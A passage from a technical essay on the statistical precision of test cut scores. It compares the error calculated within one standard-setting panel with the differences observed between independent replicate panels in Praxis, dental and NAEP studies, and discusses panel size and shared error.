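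The variance components can make that restriction look harmless. On an item with four options, a Nedelsky panelist can give only 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 or 1.00. Suppose a borderline examinee's chance of answering correctly is really 0.75. If half the panelists choose 0.50 and half choose 1.00, the average is right and the disagreement goes into the interaction component. With eight panelists and 100 such items, this disagreement would add only about 0.9 points to the standard error. But if all the panelists choose 0.50, the interaction component falls to zero and the cut score is 25 points too low.

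Changes in the components between rounds are open to similar doubts. ACT's generalizability analysis of the 1992 NAEP ratings, described in a National Academies footnote, found that the panelist and error components fell from round to round in both reading and mathematics, but the item component did not. ACT interpreted this as panelists converging and paying more attention to differences between items. That may be right, but panelists who adopted one another's item ratings would produce the same pattern, because they would disagree less while their ratings still varied as much between items.

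The bookmark method produces no item ratings to analyse. If everyone works from the same booklet, an analyst can estimate how much the bookmarks vary between panelists, or between their small groups, but not how much a different booklet would have shifted all the bookmarks. The experiment by Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues suggests that the effect of the booklet can be a large part of the error. Lee and Lewis applied generalizability theory to the bookmark method in 2008. Yin and Sconing used the theory at about the same time to compare item ratings with Mapmark, a related method that the NAEP governing board adopted.

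*Standard Errors for Performance Standards based on Bookmark Judgments* instead fits an extended Rasch model, with separate terms for panelists, items and rounds. The data are the judgments of 21 panelists over three rounds of a bookmark-type exercise for Michigan's third-grade mathematics test. The standard errors of the two lower cut scores changed little across rounds. The standard error of the highest rose from 0.15 to 0.25 units of ability, so its error variance nearly tripled, whereas later rounds usually appear more precise. These standard errors describe how well the model can locate a cut score from one panel's judgments, not how far another panel's cut score would differ.

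### Adding the panel as a facet

The calculations so far treat panelists as independent draws from the population. But their shared training, facilitator and discussion can make the whole panel stricter or more lenient than another panel of equally qualified people. The error that all members of a panel have in common is called shared panel error.

To include it, the analyst adds a panel effect g with a variance of σ_g². Panelists now belong to panels, and σ_p² is the variance between panelists on the same panel. If every panel rates the same number of items, the error variance for one panel's cut score becomes

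σ_g² + σ_p²/n_p + σ_i²/n_i + σ_gi²/n_i + σ_pi²/(n_p × n_i)

The new interaction, σ_gi², arises when a panel as a whole misjudges particular items, perhaps because a persuasive member convinced the others that an item was easy. Its contribution to the error shrinks as the test gets longer. The formula leaves σ_g² undivided because there is only one panel.

The ratings from a single panel contain no information about σ_g². Leave the items aside and write panelist j's cut score as μ + g + p_j, where p_j is that panelist's own strictness. The panel's average is μ + g + p̄, so the distance between them is

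(μ + g + p_j) − (μ + g + p̄) = p_j − p̄

The panel effect g cancels out of every measure of spread within the panel, so those measures would be the same whether g were zero or ten points. The analyst also cannot separate σ_gi² from σ_i², because an item that the whole panel has misread looks just like an item that really is easier or harder. With one panel, the estimated item component is the sum of σ_i² and σ_gi², which is a further reason not to dismiss all the item variance as real difficulty.

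The next table uses the faculty panel's components to show how much a hidden panel effect could matter. The calculations assume a 120-item test, a σ_gi² of zero, and a standard deviation of panel effects of either 2 or 4 percentage points, both invented values.

| Panelists | Standard error calculated from one panel | Actual, if panels differ by 2 points | Actual, if panels differ by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
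| 5 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 5.23 |
| 10 | 2.44 | 3.15 | 4.68 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.69 | 4.38 |
| 40 | 1.36 | 2.42 | 4.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.70 | 2.12 | 4.06 |

Increasing the panel from 10 members to 40 lowers the calculated standard error by 44 percent. If panel effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the actual standard error falls by only 10 percent, and the calculated standard error for 40 members is less than a third of the actual one. The calculated standard error is therefore more misleading for larger panels. Dividing the same people into panels that have no contact with each other reduces the panel term. With panel effects of 2 points, two panels of five would have a standard error of 2.82, compared with 3.15 for one panel of ten.

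Comparing groups within one panel does not show how much the cut score would vary between separate panels. Park divided the 15 Korean professors into four specialty groups (medicine, surgery, preventive medicine and primary care) and concluded that specialty was the main source of error. The text describes panelists nested within specialties, but the formula for the design nests specialty within panelist, so it is unclear whether the largest component belongs to the specialties or to the individuals in them. Even real differences between specialties would not make the cut score less repeatable if the organisers always recruited the same mix, because those differences would affect every repetition alike. All 15 professors also attended the same workshops, so the analysis cannot show what another set of workshops would have produced.

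Estimating σ_g² takes at least two panels that have had no contact, and preferably many more, because two panels supply only one difference. NAEP's Groups A and B rated separate halves of the item pool, so the gap between their cut scores combines differences between the groups, their members and the items. If both groups had rated the same items, differences in item difficulty would not have affected the gap. The spread within each group would then have shown how large a gap to expect from the choice of panelists alone, and a larger gap would have been evidence of a panel effect.

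## Separate panels setting the same cut score

A panel effect cancels out in comparisons within a panel, but it contributes to the difference between two panels' cut scores. The most direct evidence on how much a cut score would change with a different panel therefore comes from replicate panels, which set the same cut score by the same procedure without contact. Few testing programs pay for them, and the results are mixed. For American teaching licences and a Swedish dental examination, replicate panels' final cut scores were within a few points of each other, but those of two panels of Malaysian dentists were about 16 points apart.

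### From the gap between two panels to a standard error

Suppose that two panels arrive at cut scores x_1 and x_2, and that any one panel's cut score has a variance of σ² around the long-run average. If the panels are independent, the gap d = x_1 − x_2 has a variance of 2σ². The average gap is zero, so the average of d² is 2σ², which gives

estimated standard error of one panel's cut score = |d| / √2

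Programs that convene two panels often report the average of the two cut scores. Averaging halves the variance, so

estimated standard error of the average = |d| / 2

If two panels set cut scores of 68 and 72 on a 100-mark test, the standard error is 2.8 marks for either panel alone and 2.0 marks for their average of 70. Testing programs tend to publish the standard error of the average, using a formula that Brennan set out in a 2002 technical note. Multiplying the published figure by √2 gives the standard error of a single panel's cut score.

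To combine k pairs, the analyst squares the gaps, adds them up and takes

√(Σd² / 2k)

as the standard error for one panel. This assumes that the standard error is about the same for every pair. One pair alone gives a very rough estimate. If cut scores follow a normal curve, |d|/√2 is smaller than the true standard error 68 percent of the time, and less than half of it 38 percent of the time. More panels narrow the range:

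| Evidence | 95 percent range for the true standard error, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| One pair of panels | 0.45 to 32 |
| One set of three panels | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 6 pairs | 0.64 to 2.2 |
| 12 pairs | 0.72 to 1.7 |
| 16 pairs | 0.74 to 1.5 |

In the example, the standard error is estimated at 2.8 marks, with a range of 1.3 to 90, so two panels give no useful upper limit on it. A 95 percent interval for the average of the two panels uses a multiplier of 12.7 instead of 1.96, which gives 70 ± 25 marks.

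A small gap between two panels' cut scores is also weaker evidence than a large one. Two panels that each have a standard error of 3 marks will set cut scores within one mark of each other about 19 percent of the time by chance. But if each had a standard error of only 1 mark, their cut scores would almost never differ by 6 marks.

An analyst who has the individual panelists' cut scores can compare the gap with the standard errors calculated inside the two panels, SE_1 and SE_2. If the choice of panelists were the only source of error, the gap would have a standard deviation of

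√(SE_1² + SE_2²)

If each panel's cut score has a standard error of 1.5 marks, the difference between two panels' cut scores has a standard error of 2.1 marks, and a gap of 4 or more would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Gaps that are regularly larger than this indicate a panel effect. The variance of this effect, σ_g², can be estimated by averaging d²/2 over many pairs of panels, where d is the gap between the two cut scores, and subtracting the average squared standard error within panels.

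### Panels that agreed

The largest set of replicate panels comes from the Praxis tests for American teachers and school leaders. For each of 16 tests, ETS formed two panels of up to 25 educators from the same group of states. Tannenbaum reports standard errors from 0.43 to 2.14 points, with an average of 1.29. Each standard error is half the difference between the two panels' cut scores (d/2), so the panels differed by 0.9 to 4.3 points, with an average of 2.6. Two draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the standard error of a single panel's cut score would be about 2.3 points.

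That is close to what the choice of panelists alone might produce. The two panels for the 2023 special education test, with about 15 members each, had standard errors between 1.5 and 2.4 marks. The comparison is rough because the 2023 test was not one of the 16, but it provides no evidence of a large panel effect.

The Praxis panels were not fully separate, however. The first panel spent about two hours describing the minimum knowledge and skills that a candidate needs to pass. The second panel received that description and added examples of how a candidate might show each skill. The same researcher facilitated both panels, partly to pass on the history of the description. Tannenbaum explains that the design deliberately holds the description constant so that only the educators differ. Any fault in the description would affect both panels alike, so comparing their cut scores would not reveal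 it. The standard error of 2.3 points therefore describes how much the cut score would vary with new panelists but the same description and facilitator.

*Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments* (Tannenbaum and Kannan, 2015) examined nine licensing tests for educators, each with two independent panels of 14 to 23 members. According to Ho and colleagues, the study found minimal differences between panels in both the item ratings and the final cut scores, and discussion did not affect the consistency. Perhaps the panels were already so close that discussion could do little to bring them closer.

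Norcini and Shea (1992) studied Angoff ratings for two medical examinations. Ho and colleagues report that four independent panels gave consistent ratings, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the panels' average item ratings. Correlations ignore differences in strictness, so the average cut scores are more relevant here. They also stayed consistent, including in a follow-up two years later in which panelists saw no data on candidates' performance.

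Panels can agree with far less in common. Dentists who trained outside the European Union must pass a theoretical examination before they can practise in Sweden, and teachers at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm set its pass mark. For *Consistency between inter-institutional panels*, Dalum, Paulsson and colleagues (2024) recruited ten clinical teachers from Malmö University to rate three of the examinations again. The Malmö teachers had never used the Angoff method and did not see the Stockholm ratings. Neither panel received training or held a meeting. Panelists judged whether a minimally qualified dentist would answer each item correctly, with yes counted as 1, maybe as 0.3 and no as 0.

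The Stockholm panels of 10 to 12 members set pass marks of 73 to 75 percent, and the Malmö panel set pass marks of 72 to 74 percent. The gap on any one examination was therefore at most about 3 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 2 for one panel. The three comparisons are not independent, because the same ten people rated all three examinations for Malmö and some of the Stockholm panelists served more than once. A consistent difference in strictness between the two universities' teachers would have appeared in all three comparisons, so its absence counts as one piece of evidence rather than three.

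Dalum and colleagues also found no significant difference between the panels' ratings of individual items. This test could easily miss a difference in strictness, because ratings vary so much from item to item. On the second examination, the panels' median item ratings differed by 6 percentage points, but the difference was not significant.

The two panels' item ratings correlated at 0.88 with each other but at only 0.49 and 0.45 with candidates' performance. Panelists in both cities seem to have shared ideas about which items were hard, but the candidates' results did not match them. The candidates had trained in other countries, so items that are easy for a borderline Swedish graduate might have been hard for them. But the pattern is also consistent with panels agreeing because they make the same mistakes, which replication cannot detect.

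### Panels that disagreed

Ho and colleagues matched two panels of dental specialists on gender, ethnicity, teaching experience, academic rank and specialty, and trained all 12 panelists together before sending them to separate rooms. Each panel set cut scores for 20 multiple-choice questions and 10 short-answer questions, first with the Angoff method and then with the Ebel method. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last two columns are calculated from the gap between the panels (d/√2) and the spread within them (s/√n, combined over both panels).

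| Questions and method | Panel A | Panel B | Gap | Standard error implied by the gap | Standard error calculated inside panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, Angoff | 49.3 | 65.8 | 16.5 | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| Multiple-choice, Ebel | 47.4 | 55.9 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Short-answer, Angoff | 52.0 | 56.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Short-answer, Ebel | 48.3 | 47.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

The first gap is too large to be explained by chance in who was chosen for each panel. Given the spread within the panels, chance would produce gaps with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the actual gap was 12 times that. Ho and colleagues' significance test also implies that every member of Panel B ended with a higher cut score than every member of Panel A. An analyst with only one of these panels would have reported a standard error of about 1 point and had no reason to doubt it.

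The panels agreed almost exactly on the short-answer questions when they used the Ebel method, so Panel B was not simply stricter. The method may have left panelists less room to differ. The study reports one agreed set of success rates for the Ebel categories, ranging from 80 percent for easy, essential items to 10 percent for difficult, additional ones. If both panels used these rates, they could differ only in how they sorted the items.

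Ho and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions are harder to judge because panelists must predict how tempting the wrong answers will be. They also point out that Panel B was more experienced, with a median of 21.5 years of teaching compared with 14 for Panel A. A lecturer from the dental school moderated Panel A, and a psychometrician moderated Panel B. All four of Panel A's cut scores were within about 3 points of the faculty's existing pass mark of 50 percent, so its members may have stayed close to a familiar number. With only one pair of panels, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered.

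In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) analysed six standard-setting exercises, each with three panels, and used generalizability theory to separate the panel effect from other sources of error. The panel effect made up a large part of the error variance in four of the exercises, but in some cases it was negligible. They concluded that variability within one panel is best treated as a lower bound on variability across replications.

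The exercises without a noticeable panel effect do not show that some kinds of exercise are free of panel effects, because chance could produce such results. If the panel effect contributed as much error as the choice of panelists in every exercise, an estimate from only three panels would still be zero or below about 39 percent of the time, so two or three such results would be expected in six exercises. Chance is a much poorer explanation of the four large effects. If panel effects did not exist, they would appear to make up at least half of the error in about 14 percent of exercises, and the probability of four or more such results in six exercises is about 0.4 percent.

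Margolis and Clauser also studied 18 panels in their work on performance data for medical licensing examinations, and these may be the same 18. If so, panels could still differ a good deal from one another even when their members saw the same kind of performance data and came to agree more closely within each panel. The USMLE, the US licensing examination for physicians, still uses several panels. When its management committee last reviewed the pass mark for the first part of the examination, it considered recommendations from independent panels that met in September and October 2024.

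The same two panels can also set similar cut scores with one method and different ones with another. In Pitoniak's (2002) *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, two panels used two methods on an accountancy examination, in opposite orders. In the Direct Consensus method, panelists estimate how many items in each group of related items a borderline candidate would answer correctly, and then try to agree on a cut score. In the Item Cluster method, they rate examples of candidates' answers to each group of items. The two panels' cut scores were consistent with each other when they used the Item Cluster method, but not when they used Direct Consensus.

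Yet the Item Cluster cut scores were so low that they gave unusually high pass rates for the examination, and panelists said they had made little use of the complete answer profiles that the method depends on. The Direct Consensus cut scores were less repeatable but gave more plausible pass rates. Results from Pitoniak's panels and the Malaysian panels both suggest that the size of a panel effect depends on the task as well as on the panelists.

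### Twelve pairs of panels in the 2011 NAEP studies

In 2011, NAEP's governing board tried to find the scores on its twelfth-grade mathematics and reading scales at which students are academically prepared for college or for training in one of five occupations. For college and for each occupation, it convened two panels in mathematics and two in reading, making 12 pairs. Measured Progress and WestEd's technical report, *National Assessment of Educational Progress Judgmental Standard Setting (JSS)* (2012), gives each panel's cut score and standard error after each of three rounds.

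Most panels had nine or ten members, but the four panels for automotive technicians had five to eight. The organisers balanced the two panels in each pair on members' professional roles, gender, region and ethnicity. Both panels used the bookmark method with a success probability of 0.67 and the same description of borderline performance. The organisers added a different constant to each panel's scale to discourage members from comparing results across panels during the workshop.

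A panel's cut score was the median of its members' cut scores. Since s/√n does not apply to a median, Measured Progress and WestEd estimated the standard error in two other ways, which gave similar results. One was the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 random samples from the panel's cut scores and takes the standard deviation of their medians. The other was the Maritz-Jarrett procedure, which calculates how likely each of the panel's cut scores is to be the median of a new sample.

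The first table shows the gap between the two panels' medians, in points on the NAEP scale:

| Activity | Maths, round 1 | Maths, round 3 | Reading, round 1 | Reading, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | 12 | 12.5 | 30.5 | 14.5 |
| Automotive technician | 34 | 3.5 | 27.5 | 14.5 |
| Practical nurse | 2 | 15.5 | 26 | 19 |
| Pharmacy technician | 40 | 2 | 18.5 | 22 |
| Computer support specialist | 17 | 20 | 12.5 | 15 |
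| Heating and cooling technician | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Measured Progress and WestEd published d/2 for each pair but did not compare the gaps with the standard errors inside the panels. The next table makes that comparison, using new calculations from their published medians and Maritz-Jarrett standard errors. The rows labelled "between panels" combine the six gaps as √(Σd²/2k), and those labelled "inside panels" give the root mean square of the 12 panels' standard errors.

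| Standard error of one panel's cut score | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, between panels | 16.3 | 12.7 | 8.4 |
| Maths, inside panels | 9.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading, between panels | 15.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Reading, inside panels | 9.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

In every round and both subjects, the panels' cut scores differed about 1.7 to 2.6 times as much as the spread among their members would predict. Six pairs give only a rough estimate, but the standard error calculated within panels is below the 95 percent range for the true standard error in all six comparisons. Combining the two subjects and subtracting the panelists' part of the variance leaves a panel effect with a standard deviation of about 13 points in round 1 and 9 in round 3.

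The excess appeared in round 1, before panelists had seen one another's bookmarks. But they had already trained together and discussed the items at their tables, so even their first bookmarks were not fully independent. The round 3 figure is harder to interpret because the panelists' bookmarks had converged by then, which shrank the standard errors within each panel. Measured Progress and WestEd note that those standard errors are, in theory, valid only for the first round.

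These panels also show whether convergence within a panel makes its cut score more repeatable. Between the first and third rounds, the standard error fell in 22 of the 24 panels, and on average it almost halved. Over the same rounds, the cut scores moved closer together in six of the 12 pairs of panels and further apart in the other six. The two mathematics panels for practical nurses, for example, began 2 points apart and finished 15.5 apart. If panelists had mainly been correcting their own errors, the paired panels should have moved closer together.

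The improvement in mathematics, from 16.3 to 8.4, comes entirely from two pairs. The gap fell from 34 points to 3.5 for automotive technicians and from 40 to 2 for pharmacy technicians, and it grew in the other four pairs. One of the pharmacy panels had a median cut score of 214 in the first round and 206 in the second. The organisers then showed its members what percentage of students would reach their cut score, which would have been about 6 percent if scores followed a normal curve. Eight of the nine panelists lowered their cut scores, and the median fell to 176. The other pharmacy panel's median had been 174 since the first round.

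Measured Progress and WestEd do not say why the panel moved, but the feedback is the obvious explanation. The panelists may have realised that their standard was unreasonable, or they may have changed it only because the number alarmed them. This pair began further apart than any other and ended with the smallest published standard error of all 12. The report gives the pair's average cut score as 175, with a 95 percent interval of 173 to 177. That interval uses a multiplier of 1.96, and the correct multiplier for a single pair would widen it to 162 to 188.

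The two mathematics panels for computer support specialists set final cut scores of 164.5 and 184.5. If scores follow a normal curve, about 37 percent of twelfth-graders would count as prepared under the lower cut score and about 18 percent under the higher one. Relative to the spread among students, the final gaps between panels were on average about twice as large as those between the 1992 NAEP groups.

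Differences in the items explain little of this. Each panel in a pair worked with about 60 to 65 percent of the unreleased items, and the two panels had about 30 items in common. The first reading panel's items were 8.6 points harder on average, and harder booklets can shift bookmarks. But all six pairs used the same two sets of reading items, so this effect should have pushed every gap in the same direction. In the final round, the panel with the harder items set the higher cut score in three pairs and the lower one in the other three.

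The organisers also suspected that the facilitators influenced the cut scores. Each subject had four facilitators, who each ran one panel in each of three workshops. Edward Haertel, a member of the studies' technical committee, tested whether some facilitators' panels consistently set higher cut scores than others. He detected no effect on the final cut scores in either subject, but the tests had little power because they compared four facilitators using only 12 panels, or 16 when he included a pilot.

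The individual results also suggest that neither facilitator was always strict or always lenient. The same two facilitators ran the reading panels for college, practical nurses and computer support specialists. The first facilitator's panel set a final cut score 14.5 points lower than the second's for college, 19 points higher for nurses and 15 points lower for computer support. A facilitator could still have influenced each panel differently, depending on what its members said, and Haertel's tests would not have detected that.

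### Whether shared conditions explain the difference

The studies that found agreement might have held more conditions constant than those that found disagreement. The table compares the four studies that describe their procedures in enough detail:

| Study | Description of the borderline | Facilitators | Performance data | Discussion | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum | Second panel used the first panel's | Same | None | Yes | 0.9 to 4.3 points |
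| Dalum and colleagues | Written instructions only | None | None | None | At most about 3 percentage points |
| Ho and colleagues | Brief definition from a joint workshop | Different | None | Yes | 0.4 to 16.5 percentage points |
| Measured Progress and WestEd | Same for both panels | Different | Yes | Yes | 2 to 22 scale points |

The studies use different scales, so their gaps are not directly comparable, but in the last two studies the gaps between panels are also far too large to be explained by the spread within them.

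Ho and colleagues suggest that panels in some earlier studies agreed because their members had seen how hard the items were for real candidates, which would pull panels towards the same cut score. But the Praxis panels, the Swedish panels and the panels in Norcini and Shea's follow-up agreed without any data, and the NAEP panels disagreed despite having plenty. The kind of data may matter. Item difficulties are the same for every panel, whereas the NAEP organisers chose sample test booklets from students who had scored near each panel's own cut score. Panels that started with very different cut scores therefore saw different booklets, which would have done less to bring them together.

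A shared description of the borderline does not explain the pattern either. The NAEP panels had one and still disagreed, and the Swedish panels agreed even though they had only written instructions. However, teachers in Stockholm and Malmö work towards the same national learning outcomes, which may have served the same purpose as a description.

Panel size partly explains why cut scores differed more between the Malaysian and NAEP panels than between the Praxis panels. The Praxis panels averaged about 17 members, while the Malaysian panels had six and the NAEP panels had five to ten, and cut scores from small panels vary more. But the standard errors calculated within each panel already account for its size, and the Malaysian and NAEP gaps were larger than those standard errors predict.

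The panelists' familiarity with the standard may also have contributed. Teachers and dentists judging entry to their own professions have met many people near the borderline. The NAEP panelists had to decide how well a future heating and cooling technician should do on a school test that nobody had designed for that purpose, and some considered entire areas of the test irrelevant to the job. But the Malaysian dentists disagreed even though they were judging final-year students they taught themselves.

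The difference in facilitators best fits the pattern of agreement between panels. The Praxis panels shared a facilitator and the Swedish panels had none, while the Malaysian and NAEP panels discussed their judgments under different facilitators. A shared facilitator can answer questions and settle misunderstandings in the same way for both panels, and panelists who never meet can't all be swayed in one direction by discussion. Discussion alone does not seem to make panels set different cut scores, since the Praxis panels had it too. But the evidence comes from four studies that also differed in method, panel size, number of items and subject, and the NAEP studies found no facilitator who was consistently strict.

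If a shared facilitator or description explains the close agreement on the Praxis tests, the standard error of 2.3 points is too small for a program in which the next panel would have a new facilitator and write its own description. Researchers could test the facilitator's effect by convening some pairs of panels under one facilitator and other pairs under two, with everything else the same. This would be expensive, because even with 12 pairs in each condition, or 48 panels in all, the difference would be statistically significant only if one standard error were at least about 1.8 times the other.

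## Panel size, similar panelists and shared error

Most programs convene a single panel, so the organisers mainly have to decide how many people to invite and how similar they should be. These choices are connected because people with the same training and experience probably share more errors, and a larger panel does not average out shared errors.

### Recommended panel sizes

Tannenbaum cites Raymond and Reid (2001), who suggest 10 to 15 panelists, and Zieky, Perie and Livingston (2008), who caution in *Cutscores* that a panel of fewer than eight may not be defensible. Kaftandjieva lists several other recommendations. Livingston and Zieky (1982) recommended at least five panelists, and the Council of Europe's pilot manual recommends at least ten. Biddle (1993) based a figure of seven to ten on court cases and personal experience. Hurtz and Hertz (1999) recommend 10 to 15, and theirs is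 the only recommendation for which Kaftandjieva mentions a statistical analysis.

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the same range of 10 to 15 panelists and attribute it to research but don't name any studies. More generally, Katz, in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*, describes a literature full of practical rules of thumb, none based on detailed knowledge of what panelists think about when they make judgments.

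A formula can give a panel size only after someone decides how much error is acceptable. According to *Insights into the Angoff method*, Jaeger showed in 1991 that it would take at least 87 randomly chosen panelists to be 95 percent sure of an error no larger than one test item. If he used the one-line formula, panelists' cut scores must have had a standard deviation of about 4.8 items (√87 / 1.96). With that spread, the 95 percent margin would be 2.4 items for 15 panelists, 3.0 for ten, 3.3 for eight and 4.2 for five. Following the usual advice therefore gives a margin two and a half to three times as wide as Jaeger's.

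The time panels take is one reason to accept it. Zieky and Perie give the example of reading and mathematics tests in six grades, with a separate panel for each test. Twelve panels averaging 13 people and meeting for two days use 312 days of panelists' time and 96 days of staff time. Each extra seat on every panel would add 24 days. Some subjects also have few experts to invite. Tannenbaum notes that a single American state may not be able to find even eight suitable teachers of physics or economics. The Praxis panels have up to 25 members because ETS wanted more states represented, and Tannenbaum considers that still small enough for the members to interact.

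### A simulation of 4,900 panels

*Insights into the Angoff method* simulated panels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 80 people judging tests of 5 to 80 items, with 100 panels for each of the 49 combinations of panel size and test length. The researchers set the true cut score at zero for every item, so any other result was an error.

Each simulated panelist had three attributes:

- **Accuracy** determined the size of the random errors in the panelist's ratings. The researchers treated it as equivalent to expertise.
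- **Stringency** was a constant error that made all of a panelist's ratings too high or too low.
- **Leadership** determined how much weight the panelist's ratings carried in the second round.

Following earlier studies, the researchers assumed that experts are stricter than other panelists and have more influence over them.

Larger panels came closer to the true cut score. On tests of ten items or fewer, adding panelists helped until there were about 30. On longer tests, going beyond 15 to 20 panelists made little difference. The researchers recommend about 15 panelists for a test of 80 items or more, at least 20 for one of about 15 items, and about 30 for one of ten.

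The second round barely changed the average error, from 0.060 to 0.061 on a scale where panelists' stringency has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers conclude that a second round is redundant unless panelists receive new data about the test. But their simulated second round only gave some panelists' ratings more weight, so it did not test whether discussion corrects mistakes such as misread items.

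The spread within a panel explained only 5.1 percent of the variation in how far panels were from the true cut score. Statistical theory predicts roughly this result, so it is not strong evidence against the standard error. When panelists' cut scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, their standard deviation is unrelated to the error in their average. The standard deviation helps to estimate how far such panels typically miss, but a panel whose members happen to agree closely is no more likely to be right than another panel of the same size.

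The researchers also recommend mixing experts and non-experts, because panels that were neither strict nor lenient on average came closest to the true cut score. This result follows largely from their assumptions. If experts are too strict and non-experts too lenient, a mixture will be nearer the truth than either group alone. They acknowledge that the effect of stringency is obvious, since they built it in, and they do not recommend mixing where there is clear evidence that the experts are not stricter.

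The recommended sizes also depend on a less obvious assumption, that each panelist's attributes are independent of the others'. Because the simulation drew them this way, no panel had a misconception that all its members shared. Real panels of 15 or even 80 members may be too small to bring the error down to the simulated level.

### How well a small panel measures its own spread

Even if panelists' errors are independent, a small panel gives a poor estimate of how much experts disagree. For cut scores that follow a normal curve, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With five panelists, 95 percent of its values lie between 0.484 and 11.14, so the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation σ runs from

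s × √(4 / 11.14) = 0.60s to s × √(4 / 0.484) = 2.87s

The next table gives this interval for several panel sizes. The last column is the 95 percent margin on either side of the cut score, calculated with Student's t distribution.

| Panelists | True standard deviation, as a multiple of s | Margin for the cut score, as a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.66 to 2.04 | 0.84 |
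| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.73 to 1.58 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.37 |

Going from five panelists to ten cuts the margin of error by about 42 percent. The change in the square root of n alone would cut it by 29 percent, and the rest of the reduction comes from estimating the spread among panelists more precisely.

About one in eleven five-member panels will have a standard deviation less than half the true one, and its members could easily mistake chance agreement for consensus. The cut scores of the ten faculty members in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* show how much the standard deviations of two small panels can differ. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points. In a deliberately extreme split, the group made up of members 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, as numbered in the paper, has a standard deviation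 of only 1.9 points, while the other five have one of 10.0. If the first group had been the whole panel, its 95 percent interval would have been 64.0 to 68.8, which excludes the ten members' average of 69.1.

### What shared error does to the formula

Suppose now that panelists' errors are correlated. Each panelist's cut score has an error with variance σ², and any two members of the same panel have errors that correlate at r. The variance of the sum of n errors then includes a covariance of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

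variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

error variance = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not. However many people join, the error variance never falls below rσ².

Shared error is the panel effect from the generalizability model in another form, so it cancels out of the spread within the panel. On average, s² equals (1 − r)σ², so the usual formula, s²/n, estimates the error variance as (1 − r)σ²/n. The true value is larger by a factor of

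[r + (1 − r)/n] / [(1 − r)/n] = 1 + nr/(1 − r)

The table shows this factor, with its square root in brackets. To correct the calculated standard error, an analyst would have to multiply it by the bracketed figure.

| Correlation between panelists' errors | 5 panelists | 8 panelists | 15 panelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 (1.2) | 1.9 (1.4) | 2.7 (1.6) |
| 0.3 | 3.1 (1.8) | 4.4 (2.1) | 7.4 (2.7) |
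| 0.5 | 6.0 (2.4) | 9.0 (3.0) | 16.0 (4.0) |

A modest correlation between panelists' errors removes most of the benefit of a larger panel. If r is 0.3, five panelists are as good as 2.3 independent ones, and 15 are as good as 2.9. An unlimited number would be only as good as 3.3.

In the generalizability model, the correlation r equals σ_g²/(σ_g² + σ_p²). For the faculty panel, the invented panel effects of 2 and 4 points correspond to correlations of about 0.07 and 0.23. The first-round gaps between the 2011 NAEP panels imply a correlation of 0.2, but this estimate is rough because those panels used medians.

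The correlation between two panelists' item ratings cannot be used as r, because it partly reflects real differences in item difficulty, which are not error. Estimating r requires several panels, and even then a misconception that every possible panel shares cannot be detected. Such a misconception counts as bias.

### Who sits on the panel

Zieky and Perie want panelists to be as representative as possible of everyone who could have served. That is hard to achieve if some kinds of expert are consistently stricter than others.

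Busch and Jaeger (1990) examined how the type of panelist, information about candidates' performance, and discussion affected standards for the National Teacher Examinations, a set of American licensing tests. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites this study as evidence that experts are stricter and more influential. It also quotes Verheggen and colleagues (2008), who found that a panelist's rating of an item reflects the panelist's "inherent stringency" and knowledge of the subject. Panelists who studied the same things may therefore find the same items easy and expect too much of a borderline examinee on all of them.

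Progress tests in Dutch medical schools sample everything a student should know by graduation, which makes a pass mark hard to set. Verhoeven, van der Steeg and colleagues (1999) asked eight recent graduates to judge 146 items with the Angoff method. In a 2002 follow-up, 14 people who wrote items for the test judged the same ones. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites the follow-up as evidence that experts set higher standards. Yet differences in strictness among the item writers made up only 1.5 percent of the variance in their ratings. An analyst who saw only those ratings would have found close agreement on strictness and no sign that recent graduates would have been more lenient.

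Professional guidance recommends mixed panels for much the same reason. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, pass on advice to include newly credentialed practitioners, experienced practitioners and educators. They think the newly credentialed often have more realistic expectations of a borderline candidate. They warn that a panel dominated by one group of practitioners might "set the bar too high". They also warn that educators have a conflict of interest if pass rates affect how others judge their teaching.

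An invented example shows what mixing does to the standard error. Qualified experts come from four equally large specialties, whose average cut scores have a standard deviation of 4 marks. Within each specialty, individuals' cut scores have a standard deviation of 6. The organisers recruit eight people:

| How the organisers recruit | Calculated standard error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|
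| At random from all four specialties | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two from each specialty | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| All from one specialty, chosen at random for each repetition | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| All from the same specialty every time | 2.1 | 2.1, plus a constant bias |

The balanced panel has a larger spread than the single-specialty panels, but its average is more dependable because every repetition includes each specialty in the same proportion. The formula slightly overstates its standard error. In the third row, the errors correlate at 0.31, and the formula gives less than half the true standard error. The small standard error in the last row is correct, but it does not include the typical 4-mark difference between that cut score and the average across all four specialties. Whether this difference matters depends on whose standard the cut score is supposed to express.

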